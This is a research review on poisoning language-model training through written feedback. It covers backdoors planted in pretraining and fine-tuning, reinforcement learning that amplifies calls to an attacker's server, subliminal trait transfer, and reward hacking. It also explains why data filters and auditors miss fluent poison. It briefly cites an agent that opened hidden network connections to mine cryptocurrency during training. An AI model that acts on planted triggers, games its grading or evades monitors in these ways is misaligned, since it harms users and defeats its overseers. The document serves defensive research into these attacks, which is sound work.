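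They then tested whether clean data would strengthen such an attachment. The poisoned examples were low-stakes tasks in which the assistant games the grading, a behaviour called reward hacking. In one, the user asks for a definition and says the score will be the proportion of technical terms. The assistant replies with little more than a list of terms. In the inoculation prompt, they told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were other tasks from the same collection, which the untrained model had answered normally under an ordinary assistant prompt.

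Every training set had 970 examples. After training on poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the examples were poisoned, the figure was 15.7%, although the model had seen one-fifth as many examples of reward hacking. Under the ordinary prompt, this second model gave misaligned answers to only 4.5%. A developer who tested only the ordinary prompt, or who trained a trial model on the suspicious examples alone, would have missed the 15.7% rate.

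The absolute increase is modest, and the researchers report each run at the point in training where it was most misaligned. That choice can't explain the result, since a model trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% by the same measure. A prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but didn't mention grading also brought out the behaviour in 9.5% of answers.

The choice of clean data mattered here too. When the researchers replaced the clean examples with a common set of general instructions, the rate under the inoculation prompt was 9.7%. With maths word problems it was 6.0%, no higher than with poison alone. They found no such effect of clean data in the financial-advice experiments, where the poisoned examples alone usually made the model misaligned.

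### A two-feature example

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Each poisoned number list has two features, the task of continuing a list and the name Michael. The two always occur together, so the poisoned data can't be used to tell which one is linked to German. Training favours whichever link requires the smaller change to the model. The researchers assume that the task is a much stronger feature than a single name, so a small change is enough to link German to the task.

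Let t be the part of the behaviour that the model ties to the task, and m the part that it ties to the name. The full behaviour counts as 1, so the poisoned examples push t + m towards 1. With the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, the penalty for changing the model is

50t² + 1,500m².

The penalty is 50 for tying the behaviour entirely to the task and 1,500 for tying it entirely to the name. It is lowest when about 96% of the behaviour is tied to the task and 3% to the name. When Michael later asks an ordinary question, the prompt contains the name but not the task, so only that 3% has any effect.

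Now add 10,000 number lists for other users. These contain the task but not the behaviour, so they push t towards 0. If t stayed at 0.96, the total squared error on these lists would be 10,000 × 0.96², or about 9,200. Tying the whole behaviour to the name would cost only 1,500, so the best solution shifts most of it there. In general, with P poisoned and C clean examples,

m = 1 / (1 + 1,500/P + 1,500/(50 + qC)),

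where q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Part of the behaviour tied to the name |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | 3% |
| 100,000 | None | 3% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 with the same task | 37% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 with the same task | 69% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 with the same task | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 with an unrelated task | 3% |

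These figures illustrate the mechanism and aren't estimates of actual rates. But two experiments support the explanation. When the researchers removed the names from all the prompts, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings. When they replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the rate of German answers was also zero.

The regression model doesn't explain every result. A different small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer Michael in German without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists. The regression model also leaves out batches, the groups of examples that real training processes together. With 100,000 clean lists and 128 examples per batch, about 500 poisoned lists were enough for Qwen3-8B to start learning the behaviour, but 400 were not. Five hundred works out to slightly less than one poisoned list per batch. Adding still more clean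 lists to the 500 lowered the rate again, so extreme dilution can still defeat a small attack.

The evidence comes from small models, and nearly all the language-model experiments trained only a small set of added weights. When the researchers trained all of Gemma's weights, it learned the behaviour in all nine runs but then lost it in six of them.

### The critique as the identifying feature

In a feedback-conditional policy, a planted phrase could work the way Michael's name did. The phrase would appear only in critiques of responses that show the attacker's chosen behaviour. The honest critiques would cover the same kinds of problem in the same format, making them close to ideal as contrasting data. If Clarke and colleagues' explanation is right, the honest critiques would help the policy tie the behaviour to the phrase rather than to maths problems in general. This is an inference, because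 Clarke and colleagues tested names, system prompts and image patches but not critiques.

If it is right, collecting more honest critiques would be a poor defence against an attacker who has already planted enough bad ones. A developer also couldn't show that a suspicious group of critiques was safe by training a trial model on them alone. If they all contained the phrase, the trial model might show no backdoor, but the same critiques could still create one in a model trained on the full dataset.

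The minimum number of poisoned examples would still protect against small attackers. Someone who wrote 1% of Luo and colleagues' critiques would place a phrase only about 50 times, so even with 2,048 examples per batch, the phrase would appear in about one batch in five. A compromised critic that placed it 5,000 times would put it in about 20 examples per batch.

Contrast could also matter less for critiques than for a user's name, because a critique describes the response it accompanies, while a name has nothing to do with speaking German. The behaviour is also visible in the response, whereas the number lists carried it only as a hidden signal. A policy might therefore learn the connection from poisoned critiques alone.

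The reward-hacking result raises a problem that can occur without an attacker. Training a policy on bad answers paired with criticism, as Luo and colleagues do, resembles inoculation prompting, because the text in the prompt accounts for the bad behaviour. If some answers cheated and were criticised for it, the policy could learn to associate such criticism with cheating, and perhaps with broader misalignment. The honest answers in the same dataset would supply the contrast. Ordinary tests with positive critiques in the prompt wouldn't reveal the problem, but a critical comment in a later prompt might.

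In self-distillation, the policy's prompt never includes the critique, so the identifying feature would have to be in the user's request. Similar requests from honest users could then supply the contrast, as long as the attacker's feedback had enough influence to teach the behaviour.

### Rules planted before the model becomes an assistant

Poison can also enter long before a developer collects any feedback. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor from pretraining could survive the clean training that turns a model into an agent. They trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then applied supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning with clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run a shell command that downloads and executes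 a script from the attacker's server.

The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a technical note saying that a certain location on the machine calls for the command. The researchers also compared two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, and such paths could occur naturally on that company's computers.

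For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, this table shows the share of prompts on which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts:

| Trigger | Rule declared in prose | Behaviour demonstrated in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| File path with the company's name | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 10.5% | 0.0% |

Over 32 attempts, an average success rate of only about 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7% result, although the true rate could be much higher. Counting any success among the 32 attempts makes sense for an attacker who needs to succeed with only one of many users, but it exaggerates the risk in any single session.

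This backdoor rarely worked straight after pretraining, when the models hadn't yet learned the format of an agent's conversations. Clean supervised fine-tuning taught them the format, and the attack's success rate for declarations with the file-path trigger rose to 92.0%. The rate stayed about the same after preference training (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%). The models almost never produced the command without the trigger, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tasks.

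Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations can overwrite, whereas declarations teach something closer to a fact about when the command is appropriate, which later training does not contradict. The file-path trigger worked just as well on paths that were not in the poisoned text, so the models had learned a general rule.

Success also increased with model size. With declarations and the file-path trigger, the success rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. In single runs with the rare string and the largest model, reducing the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 0.0005% (2,500 documents) lowered the success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%. Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many documents to make models produce gibberish, so the number required probably depends on the behaviour and on how much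 training follows.

Critiques often state rules in ordinary prose, as declarations do. This similarity matters most when developers train a policy to write critiques, because only that training applies the loss to the critic's words, as pretraining does to a document's words. The scale also differs. Here, 0.1% of the pretraining data was roughly 500,000 documents, almost as many as all the critiques in Luo and colleagues' dataset.

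### How clean reinforcement learning amplified a backdoor

Clean training can strengthen a planted behaviour more directly if the behaviour earns a reward. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, the attacker adds supervised fine-tuning examples in which the model sends the user's question to a server and uses the reply in its answer. The attacker runs the server but can't change anything in the reinforcement learning that follows.

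After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted the server in 0% to 0.2% of their answers, rarely enough that an ordinary check could miss it. The researchers then trained both models with GRPO on clean questions with known answers. By the end of this training, the models contacted the server in 40% to 98% of their answers to training questions, depending on the run, and in 13% to 30% of their answers to questions from other datasets.

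The reward caused this increase because the server gave correct answers. When three unaided attempts at a hard question fail and one that contacts the server succeeds, GRPO makes the successful attempt more likely, including its call to the server. Later attempts then call the server more often, and those calls earn rewards too. With Qwen3-8B, the rate stayed at 0% for the first 144 steps and then climbed to nearly 100% by step 300.

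In one run, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97% as its use of the attacker's server rose from 2% to 97%. Most of the gain came from the attacker's answers, but to the developer it would have looked as though the model was improving. The automatic auditors that the researchers tried rarely identified the calls to the server.

A version with a trigger needed far less poison. As the trigger, the researchers used a standard instruction to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The instruction is common in public training datasets, so it would keep appearing during clean reinforcement learning. They planted the backdoor with 30 examples in Qwen3-8B and nine in Claude Haiku 4.5. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B contacted the server on about 30% of new prompts with the trigger and 0% without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on about 73% with the trigger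 and about 7% without it.

The server could also teach the model things that earned no reward. In one experiment, it added a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer to each correct answer and told the model to copy it. The training loss excluded the server's text but included the model's answer, which now contained the recommendation. On new questions about which 3D printer to buy, Qwen3-8B's mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68%, and the preference persisted when the model didn't contact the server. The recommendation spread by accompanying something useful, as a neutral edit does in SkillOpt's carrier effect.

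When the server supplied insecure code instead, the share of insecure answers to new coding questions rose from 6% to 72%, while a model without the planted backdoor stayed at 2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the brand attack because it identified the recommendation as advertising and refused to copy it. It still contacted the server, so the attacker could read the questions it sent.

The attack needs favourable conditions. The training environment must let the model reach an outside server, and the researchers' server already had the answers to all the training and test questions. Reinforcement learning also can't reward a behaviour that never appears, and it failed to amplify the backdoor in a model the researchers had fine-tuned with a lower poisoning rate.

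Methods that learn from written feedback can amplify planted behaviour in this way only to the extent that they also use a reward, as Song and colleagues' method and OpenClaw-RL do. If an agent trained with OpenClaw-RL had already learned to consult an attacker's server, the judge would probably score the call positively whenever the server replied without an error.

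## What filters detect and what they miss

Training on clean data can leave a backdoor in place or even strengthen it, so a developer has good reason to look for poisoned critiques before training begins. Filters work well against crude poison, such as a nonsense trigger word, but much less well against poisoned text that reads normally. Critiques are also harder to filter than most training data because honest critiques contain commands too.

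### What developers disclose

Large developers describe their filters only in general terms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering for public datasets, along with steps to reduce personal information. According to OpenAI's *Privacy Designed with Intelligence* (2025), the company also excludes sites known for spam, illegal content or collecting personal data. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, mentions cleaning and filtering methods "including deduplication and classification".

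None of these descriptions singles out written feedback or mentions a check for poisoning. Yet companies do collect such feedback. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, includes in its user data the feedback that people send through the thumbs and feedback buttons. The companies may well run undisclosed checks, since a published filter is easier to evade, but outsiders can't tell.

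Safety classifiers and deduplication weren't designed to catch poisoned feedback. A safety classifier detects harmful content, so it would pass a critique written to get a brand mentioned. Deduplication would stop an attacker who pastes the same critique repeatedly, but not one who rewords it each time. It could even help an attacker who rewords, by removing short, honest comments that many people happen to write in the same words.

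Research projects that train on feedback mostly filter for usefulness, as Kleine Buening and colleagues did when they kept the conversations of dissatisfied users. Developers can also compare annotators with one another, but the annotators in Scheurer and colleagues' study disagreed so often that a dishonest annotator who misjudged a few answers in a hundred wouldn't have stood out.

### Rare strings and odd wording

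A word-frequency check compares how often each word appears in a suspect dataset and in a trusted one. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a standard backdoor dataset whose poisoned examples all contain the made-up word "BadMagick". The check flagged every poisoned example and no clean ones. A language model that searched the same data for suspicious themes also flagged every poisoned example, along with 6% of the clean ones.

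The check works less well when honest critics sometimes use the planted phrase. If they use it about as often as the attacker does, the phrase appears only twice as often as expected, but by the earlier calculation it would still produce the attacker's behaviour about half the time. The check could also flag honest critiques because they are full of product names, file paths and error codes, many of which would be rare in any trusted dataset.

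Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is under a language model. Random characters have high perplexity, so a filter can remove them by discarding the most improbable examples. But casual comments with typos and missing words also have high perplexity, so the filter may discard them while keeping a fluent poisoned critique, whose perplexity is low.

### Commands in honest critiques

Prompt-injection classifiers scan for hidden instructions. A command to the model is suspicious in itself on a web page but normal in a critique, because many of the most useful corrections a user can send are commands, such as "rewrite this" or "drop the introduction". A classifier that flagged every command would discard much of the feedback the developer wanted.

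Nobody appears to have published a test of such classifiers on training critiques, so what follows is analysis. Some injections would be easy to flag, such as a critique that tells the model to ignore its instructions or addresses the training system instead of discussing the answer. A classifier could also check whether the command is relevant to the answer. That would catch a demand for a brand name when the answer solves a maths problem, but not a request for Fernleaf, the invented note-taking app, when the answer lists note-taking apps.

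A filter could also look for commands that apply beyond one conversation, since an attacker wants a lasting change, but legitimate feedback can contain such commands too. Someone with a personal agent has good reason to say "always ask before you send an email", and SkillOpt instructs its analyst to write general rules.

Two users could send exactly the same sentence about the app Fernleaf, one because they like it and the other because its maker pays them. No classifier that sees only the sentence can tell the two users apart. The developer would need to know who wrote it and how often they had written something similar.

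### What auditors found during reinforcement learning

A language model can examine training records more flexibly than a fixed classifier can. Lai and colleagues tried both on the experiment in which clean reinforcement learning taught models to contact an attacker's server. They first ran Llama Guard 3, a model that detects harmful content, on 409 responses from the training of Claude Haiku 4.5. It flagged 13, none of which contained a call to the server.

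They then used Claude Haiku as an auditor and refined its instructions several times. With the best version, only one of the 22 responses it flagged was a real case, a precision of 4.5%. They don't report the share of the server calls that the auditor found, which matters as much as precision.

Lai and colleagues suggest that a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably notice these, and leave open whether a purpose-built detector would work. Their own result gives some reason for doubt, because the final instructions told the auditor to flag requests to outside addresses that weren't part of the task, which describes the planted calls quite well. But the instructions also told it to accept tools provided in the task, and a stronger auditor than Haiku might do better.

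Evidence from outside the transcripts may be more useful in such cases. Lai and colleagues cite ROME, an Alibaba agent that opened a hidden network connection and diverted processors to cryptocurrency mining during reinforcement learning. Training monitors missed this, but firewall alerts revealed it. However, network logs would not reveal a planted preference for a brand.

### Why most flags are false

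Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose a developer has one million critiques, 1,000 of them poisoned. The filter flags 90% of the poisoned critiques and 2% of the honest ones. It therefore flags

0.90 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 999,000 = 900 + 19,980 = 20,880

critiques, of which 900, or 4.3%, are really poisoned. The other 100 poisoned critiques stay in the data.

If people review the flags at one a minute, they need 348 hours and find one poisoned critique for every 23 they read, assuming they recognise it. A developer might instead discard everything flagged and lose only 2% of the honest data, but that 2% isn't a random sample. If the filter reacts to commands, it removes the critiques with the most specific corrections.

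A second filter with the same error rates could check the flags from the first. If the two filters' errors were independent, the share of remaining flags that are correct would rise to 67%, but 190 poisoned critiques would now escape. In practice, two filters that both react to commands would tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

Whether the 100 missed critiques would matter depends on the attack. One hundred was too few for Souly and colleagues' pretraining backdoor but enough for Hillel and colleagues' false financial news.

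### Correct answers with something extra in the reasoning

The 90% in that example is high for poison that keeps every answer correct. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered ten reasoning traces, the written steps that lead to an answer, in a set of 1,000. They left all the questions and final answers unchanged. The altered traces contained correct solutions to chemistry problems but also mentioned a made-up textbook.

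After training on this data, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model recommended the textbook in 79% of its answers about how to study organic chemistry, and never in answers on other topics. The training data contained no questions about study materials. Chemistry traces could also affect answers on an unrelated subject. When they mentioned a particular VPN service instead of the textbook, the model recommended that service in 69% of its answers about online privacy. A false belief was harder to teach. Traces that overstated how anonymous a VPN makes its users led the model to repeat that error in 22% of its privacy answers.

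Accuracy tests would have given the developer encouraging results. The model that learned to recommend the VPN scored 51.0% on a test of graduate-level science questions, up from 39.4% before any reasoning training. The gain presumably came from the 1,000 worked solutions, not from the poison.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested two filters on 100 poisoned and 100 clean traces. A perplexity threshold removed 15% of the poisoned traces and 18% of the clean ones, which is slightly worse than removing traces at random. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each trace for consistency. Filtering by these ratings caught 4% of the poisoned traces at a threshold that removed 2% of the clean ones. At a threshold that removed 14% of the clean traces, it caught 41% of the poisoned traces in which the extra passage was added at the end, but only 18% of those in which a model had blended it in.

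This table applies those rates to the invented set of one million critiques:

| Filter | Poisoned critiques flagged | Honest critiques flagged | Share of flags that are real | Poisoned critiques left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% | 100 |
| Consistency rating, strict threshold | 40 | 19,980 | 0.2% | 960 |
| Consistency rating, looser threshold, blended traces | 180 | 139,860 | 0.13% | 820 |
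| Perplexity | 150 | 179,820 | 0.08% | 850 |

The rates in the last three rows are rough estimates, because 2% or 4% means two or four traces. The clean traces also came from other subjects, such as physics and crosswords, so the filters may partly have been detecting the subject rather than the poison.

The poisoned text in *Thought-Transfer* includes the textbook's title, which appears only in a few chemistry solutions. A word-frequency check might well find it, but Chaudhari and colleagues didn't try one. A well-known brand would be harder to find in a dataset that already discusses such products.

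The same kind of attack is possible when developers train a policy to write critiques. A critic could give the right verdict on an answer, explain it properly and mention a product in passing. A developer who checked every verdict against a known answer would find no errors.

### Traits with no visible trace

Subliminal learning could give a filter even less to detect. In the original experiments, published in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), a teacher model with a trait such as a fondness for owls wrote lists of numbers. A student model trained on the lists acquired the trait, even after the researchers had removed every reference to it from the lists. Students of broadly misaligned teachers also became misaligned.

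The researchers acknowledge that favourite animals are simplistic traits, according to Nature Asia. Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Some of the clearest original results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

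Draganov and colleagues adapted the effect to ordinary questions and answers. Their teacher model, instructed to feel warmly about a target such as the United Kingdom, gave brief answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target, leaving answers such as "A software intermediary" to a request to explain what an API is. Models trained on these answers often named the target when asked for a favourite of some kind.

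The filters that had worked on "BadMagick" were nearly useless here. The word-frequency check flagged 4% to 5% of the poisoned examples, and 3.6% of a clean dataset. A language model that knew the target and exactly how the attack worked flagged between 1.4% and 5.8%. Four other methods used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to look for examples that differed from the rest or formed a separate group. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after training on what each defence left:

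| Defence | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, compared with a clean version | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language model that knows the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Activation clustering (embeddings) | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures (embeddings) | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
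| SPECTRE (embeddings) | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest (embeddings) | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on examples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Rewrite every answer with another model | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Two features of the experiment made detection harder. The attackers had already used the same language model to remove every answer it flagged as suspicious, which partly explains why it later failed as a filter (though a real attacker who knew the filter could do the same). The main datasets were also entirely poisoned, so an outlier detector had no clean majority to compare against. Mixing a few hundred poisoned critiques into many clean ones would test the embedding methods more fairly. Outlier detection can also compare gradients, the changes that each example would make to the model's weights, but Draganov and colleagues didn't test that.

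The earlier results with 40% poison suggest that the attack also needs a large share of the data. An ordinary user or a single annotator could not supply that much, but a compromised critic that writes all the feedback could.

A developer can also inspect the trained model. When Draganov and colleagues questioned models directly about their preferences, a judge found something odd in every evaluation of models poisoned with the basic attack and in 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned model. The same questions worked much less well on models that showed the preference only after a trigger.

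In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked at models' internal activity instead. They trained a detector on one backdoor and used it to recognise prompts that contained the triggers of others. Given one triggered and one clean prompt, the detector ranks the triggered one higher 60% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. This signal is useful, but it appears only when someone sends a triggered prompt to a model that already has the backdoor. The method can't identify the critiques that caused the backdoor, and the researchers haven't tested it against attackers who try to evade it.

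### When a critic could pass on a trait

Critiques are most clearly dangerous when the training loss covers the critic's words and the critic and the policy are closely related models. This would happen, for example, if a developer trained a policy to imitate critiques by a larger model built from the same base. Neither condition applies to the work of Luo and colleagues, who computed no loss on the critiques and used GPT-5-nano to critique a Qwen model.

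The first condition doesn't require number lists. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal to paraphrase ordinary text. Training students on the paraphrases raised their preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer with a Llama model and a preference for tigers. Critiques are ordinary prose too, so the result probably carries over to them, though a critic has to discuss a particular answer and may have less freedom in its wording than a paraphraser.

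Later studies have weakened the evidence for the second condition. Cloud, Le and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning*, reported that the effect occurred only when teacher and student shared a base model. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that transfer also occurred between different models, but was much weaker. Draganov and colleagues then passed preferences from Google's Gemma 3 to GPT-4.1 and several other models. The strength of the transfer was unpredictable. Fondness for Reagan appeared in 96% of one Qwen model's answers and in 6% of those from Gemma 4, a newer model from the teacher's family. Using a critic with a different base model is therefore a sensible precaution, but it may not prevent transfer.

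Self-distillation meets the second condition by design, and the teacher's probabilities may carry more of a trait than its text would. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to predict four numbers produced unrelated text for training students. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities acquired some of the skill, while one that learned only from the words the teacher had chosen picked up only the answer format.

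*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested a set-up closer to self-distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the probabilities. After about 5,000 samples, every student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than a control model did, with median increases between 0.09 and 0.31. This suggests that a message in the teacher's prompt could shift a preference even when the answers are about other subjects. But the teacher had the same preference on every sample, so a user would have to send similar messages in thousands of conversations to imitate it. Kleine Buening and colleagues also saw almost no training signal from messages unrelated to the answer.

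Tests on a small sample can miss poisoning. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, trained student models on number lists from a teacher model instructed to be evil. Judge models rated 10.7% of the students' answers unsafe after 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. When the teacher was instead given a favourite animal, 1,000 examples often taught the student to prefer the wrong one, such as lions when the teacher preferred tigers. A pilot run on a few thousand critiques could therefore look harmless or point to the wrong trait. Such audits can also fail because clean data can strengthen planted behaviour, so a suspicious batch may be harmless alone but harmful in the full mixture.

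### Judges that pass on a trait through scores

A developer could try to close this channel by keeping only the judge's verdicts. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether these one-bit choices could still carry a preference. A neutral Qwen model wrote five number lists for each prompt. A second copy, instructed to love cats, marked one list as best and one as worst, and the researchers trained the first copy on those labels.

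With DPO, the student's preference for cats rose by 5.5 points compared with a control. When the researchers swapped the labels, it fell by 7.9 points. Results varied by animal and were weakest for pandas. The researchers chose each pair by comparing how probable the lists were with and without the instruction to love cats. This method extracts far more of the judge's bias than asking it for a verdict would. They made only a preliminary attempt with judges that answer in words.

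Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a weaker version of the effect with GRPO. Small Llama and Qwen models wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal scored them. The models' preference moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 usable combinations of model, judge, task and animals. The typical change was small, about 7% in the relative likelihood of two animals' names, and in several combinations the animal the model named hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of the other model family. However, when they repeated the experiment with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those dispositions reached the students' answers.

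Choosing which honest examples to keep can be enough to poison a model. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a small model scored 740,000 existing preference pairs by how well they matched a prompt describing a trait. Training on 25,000 selected pairs made models more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on a random subset. Earlier work on this selection method found that the effect carries over to different student models.

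No single pair in that selection is false, so a filter that examines examples one at a time has nothing to remove. A quality filter also selects examples, so an attacker who corrupted the model that scores critiques could make the filter keep a biased subset of honest critiques and discard the rest. Nobody has tried this with critiques, and Fendley and colleagues note that researchers have barely studied poisoning by deletion. A developer who had saved the removed critiques could look for this attack by comparing them with the ones the filter kept.

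## Defences that do not depend on spotting bad text

A filter relies on a critique's wording, and a hostile critique can use the same words as an honest one. Developers can instead limit the harm a critique does once it is in the training data. The best-studied approach is to train a model to ignore instructions in any text it should treat as data. This approach conflicts with the use of written feedback, because a comment such as "drop the introduction" is an instruction from outside, and it is useless for training unless some model acts on it.

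### Ignoring instructions in data

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text in a prompt. Typically the developer's system prompt ranks highest, then the user's messages, then web pages, files and tool outputs. Developers train the model to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict, and to use the lowest-ranked text only as information.

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) applies this idea to open-weight models by giving untrusted data its own field in the prompt. The researchers insert an instruction into that field and use DPO to train the model to prefer an answer that ignores the instruction over one that obeys it. With Qwen3.6-27B, this cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 98.9% to 6.4% on a benchmark called SEP, and from 26.7% to 2.2% on AgentDojo, which tests agents that use tools. Scores on seven tests of ordinary ability fell by at most about two points.

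Fixed attacks are a weak test of a defence because a real attacker can adapt to it, as Nasr and colleagues showed for prompt-based defences. *PISmith* (2026) automates this adaptation by using reinforcement learning to train an attacker model against a particular target. In August 2026, *SecOPD* reported results for this method against four versions of Qwen3.6-27B. The attacker had ten attempts at each SEP example, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt worked.

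| Version of the model | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, PISmith | Average score on seven ordinary benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.4% | 97.9% | 88.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| GRPO with a judge of each answer | 15.0% | 61.2% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 88.1% |

Meta-SecAlign's 28.9% against fixed attacks is well above the 6.4% its own paper reports for the same benchmark and base model, so the result also depends on the details of the test.

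SecOPD probably does better because it scores each token separately. In one example, the prompt was to explain biodiversity, and the injection was an instruction to add a sentence about winter. The Meta-SecAlign and GRPO versions explained biodiversity correctly and then added the sentence. Training that gives the whole answer a single score handles such mixtures badly. SecOPD compares each token's probability with and without the injection, so it can discourage the extra sentence and keep the explanation.

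The 9.0% figure comes from tests against one kind of attacker, and stronger ones may follow. When *PISmith* tested seven other defences on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, each either failed to stop the attack or made the model much less useful. For commercial models, *Semantic Overlays* (2026) cites a benchmark on which 76% of injections worked against GPT-4o-mini and 70% against GPT-5, although OpenAI had hardened both. Those models are now old, and newer ones may resist injection better.

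### Protecting a teacher copy or a critic

Suppose a developer used SecOPD to protect the teacher copy in self-distillation, treating users' follow-up messages as untrusted data. If the defence worked perfectly, the teacher would score the old answer as though the message weren't there, and every token would have an advantage of zero. This would block the hostile request to recommend Fernleaf, but it would also block useful complaints such as "I said YES or NO only". An instruction hierarchy doesn't solve this, because under it the model is meant to follow the user, and the attacker is a user. *SecOPD* explicitly excludes malicious users from its scope, as does *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025).

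These defences could still protect the teacher from text that an honest user pastes into a message. A chat interface could record which parts the user pasted, and the developer could put those parts in the untrusted field. The teacher could then use a pasted error log as information without obeying a command inside it. This requires a reliable record of what the user typed, since SecOPD assumes trusted text has already been separated from untrusted text.

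A critic is easier to protect than a teacher copy because its instructions come from the developer, and it has to assess the web page and the answer without obeying either. In the earlier example, the critic obeyed a hidden instruction in 200 of 250 critiques. If the rates against PISmith carried over, a critic with SecOPD would write about 23 poisoned critiques out of 250, and one with Meta-SecAlign about 235. The highlighting defence also uses tags to separate instructions from data, but it doesn't train the model to respect that separation.

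A protected critic must still read the text properly, but some defences work by making the model ignore injected text. A critic that ignores it can't point out that a summary has copied a command from the page. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) examined cases in which an undefended model had obeyed an injection. With SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, the model faithfully processed the injected text as data in 54.0% of these cases and ignored it in 36.6%. With DefensiveTokens, a few specially optimized tokens that a developer adds to the prompt, it processed the text as data in 26.8% and ignored it in 60.3%.

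*Erase the Injected Region* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with spoken injections in audio recordings. A defence called ARGUS almost eliminated obedience to fixed attacks, but a 3-billion-parameter model using it answered only 33.1% of questions about the attacked recordings correctly, compared with 59.4% for clean ones. On attacked recordings, SecOPD reached 58.5% and Meta-SecAlign 54.0%.

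Defensive training can also make a model react to superficial cues in harmless text, according to *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026). Developers who use one model as both critic and teacher may therefore prefer DefensiveTokens, despite their weaker results, because they can add the tokens when the model reads a web page and leave them out when it reads feedback.

### Recording and capping contributors

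Other defences don't depend on how a model reads the text. Koh and colleagues tested one of them, clean validation data, on skill files. Nobody appears to have published tests of the others on poisoned critiques, so we can only infer their value from how they work and from related experiments.

One defence is to record who wrote each critique and cap the number that any one account can contribute. Suppose a developer has 10,000 critiques from 500 accounts. Five hostile accounts wrote 200 critiques each, 1,000 in total, or 10% of the data. The other 495 accounts wrote 9,000, about 18 each. A cap of 20 per account cuts the hostile critiques from 1,000 to 100. If the honest accounts are about equally active, the cap removes none of theirs, and the poisoning rate falls to 100 / 9,100, or 1.1%.

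The attacker can respond by opening more accounts. With h hostile accounts, the rate becomes 20h / (20h + 9,000):

| Hostile accounts | Hostile critiques kept | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 200 | 2.2% |
| 25 | 500 | 5.3% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 10.0% |

Forty-five extra accounts undo the gain completely. Creating that many is easy where an email address is enough to sign up, but hard where a contractor checks annotators' identity documents.

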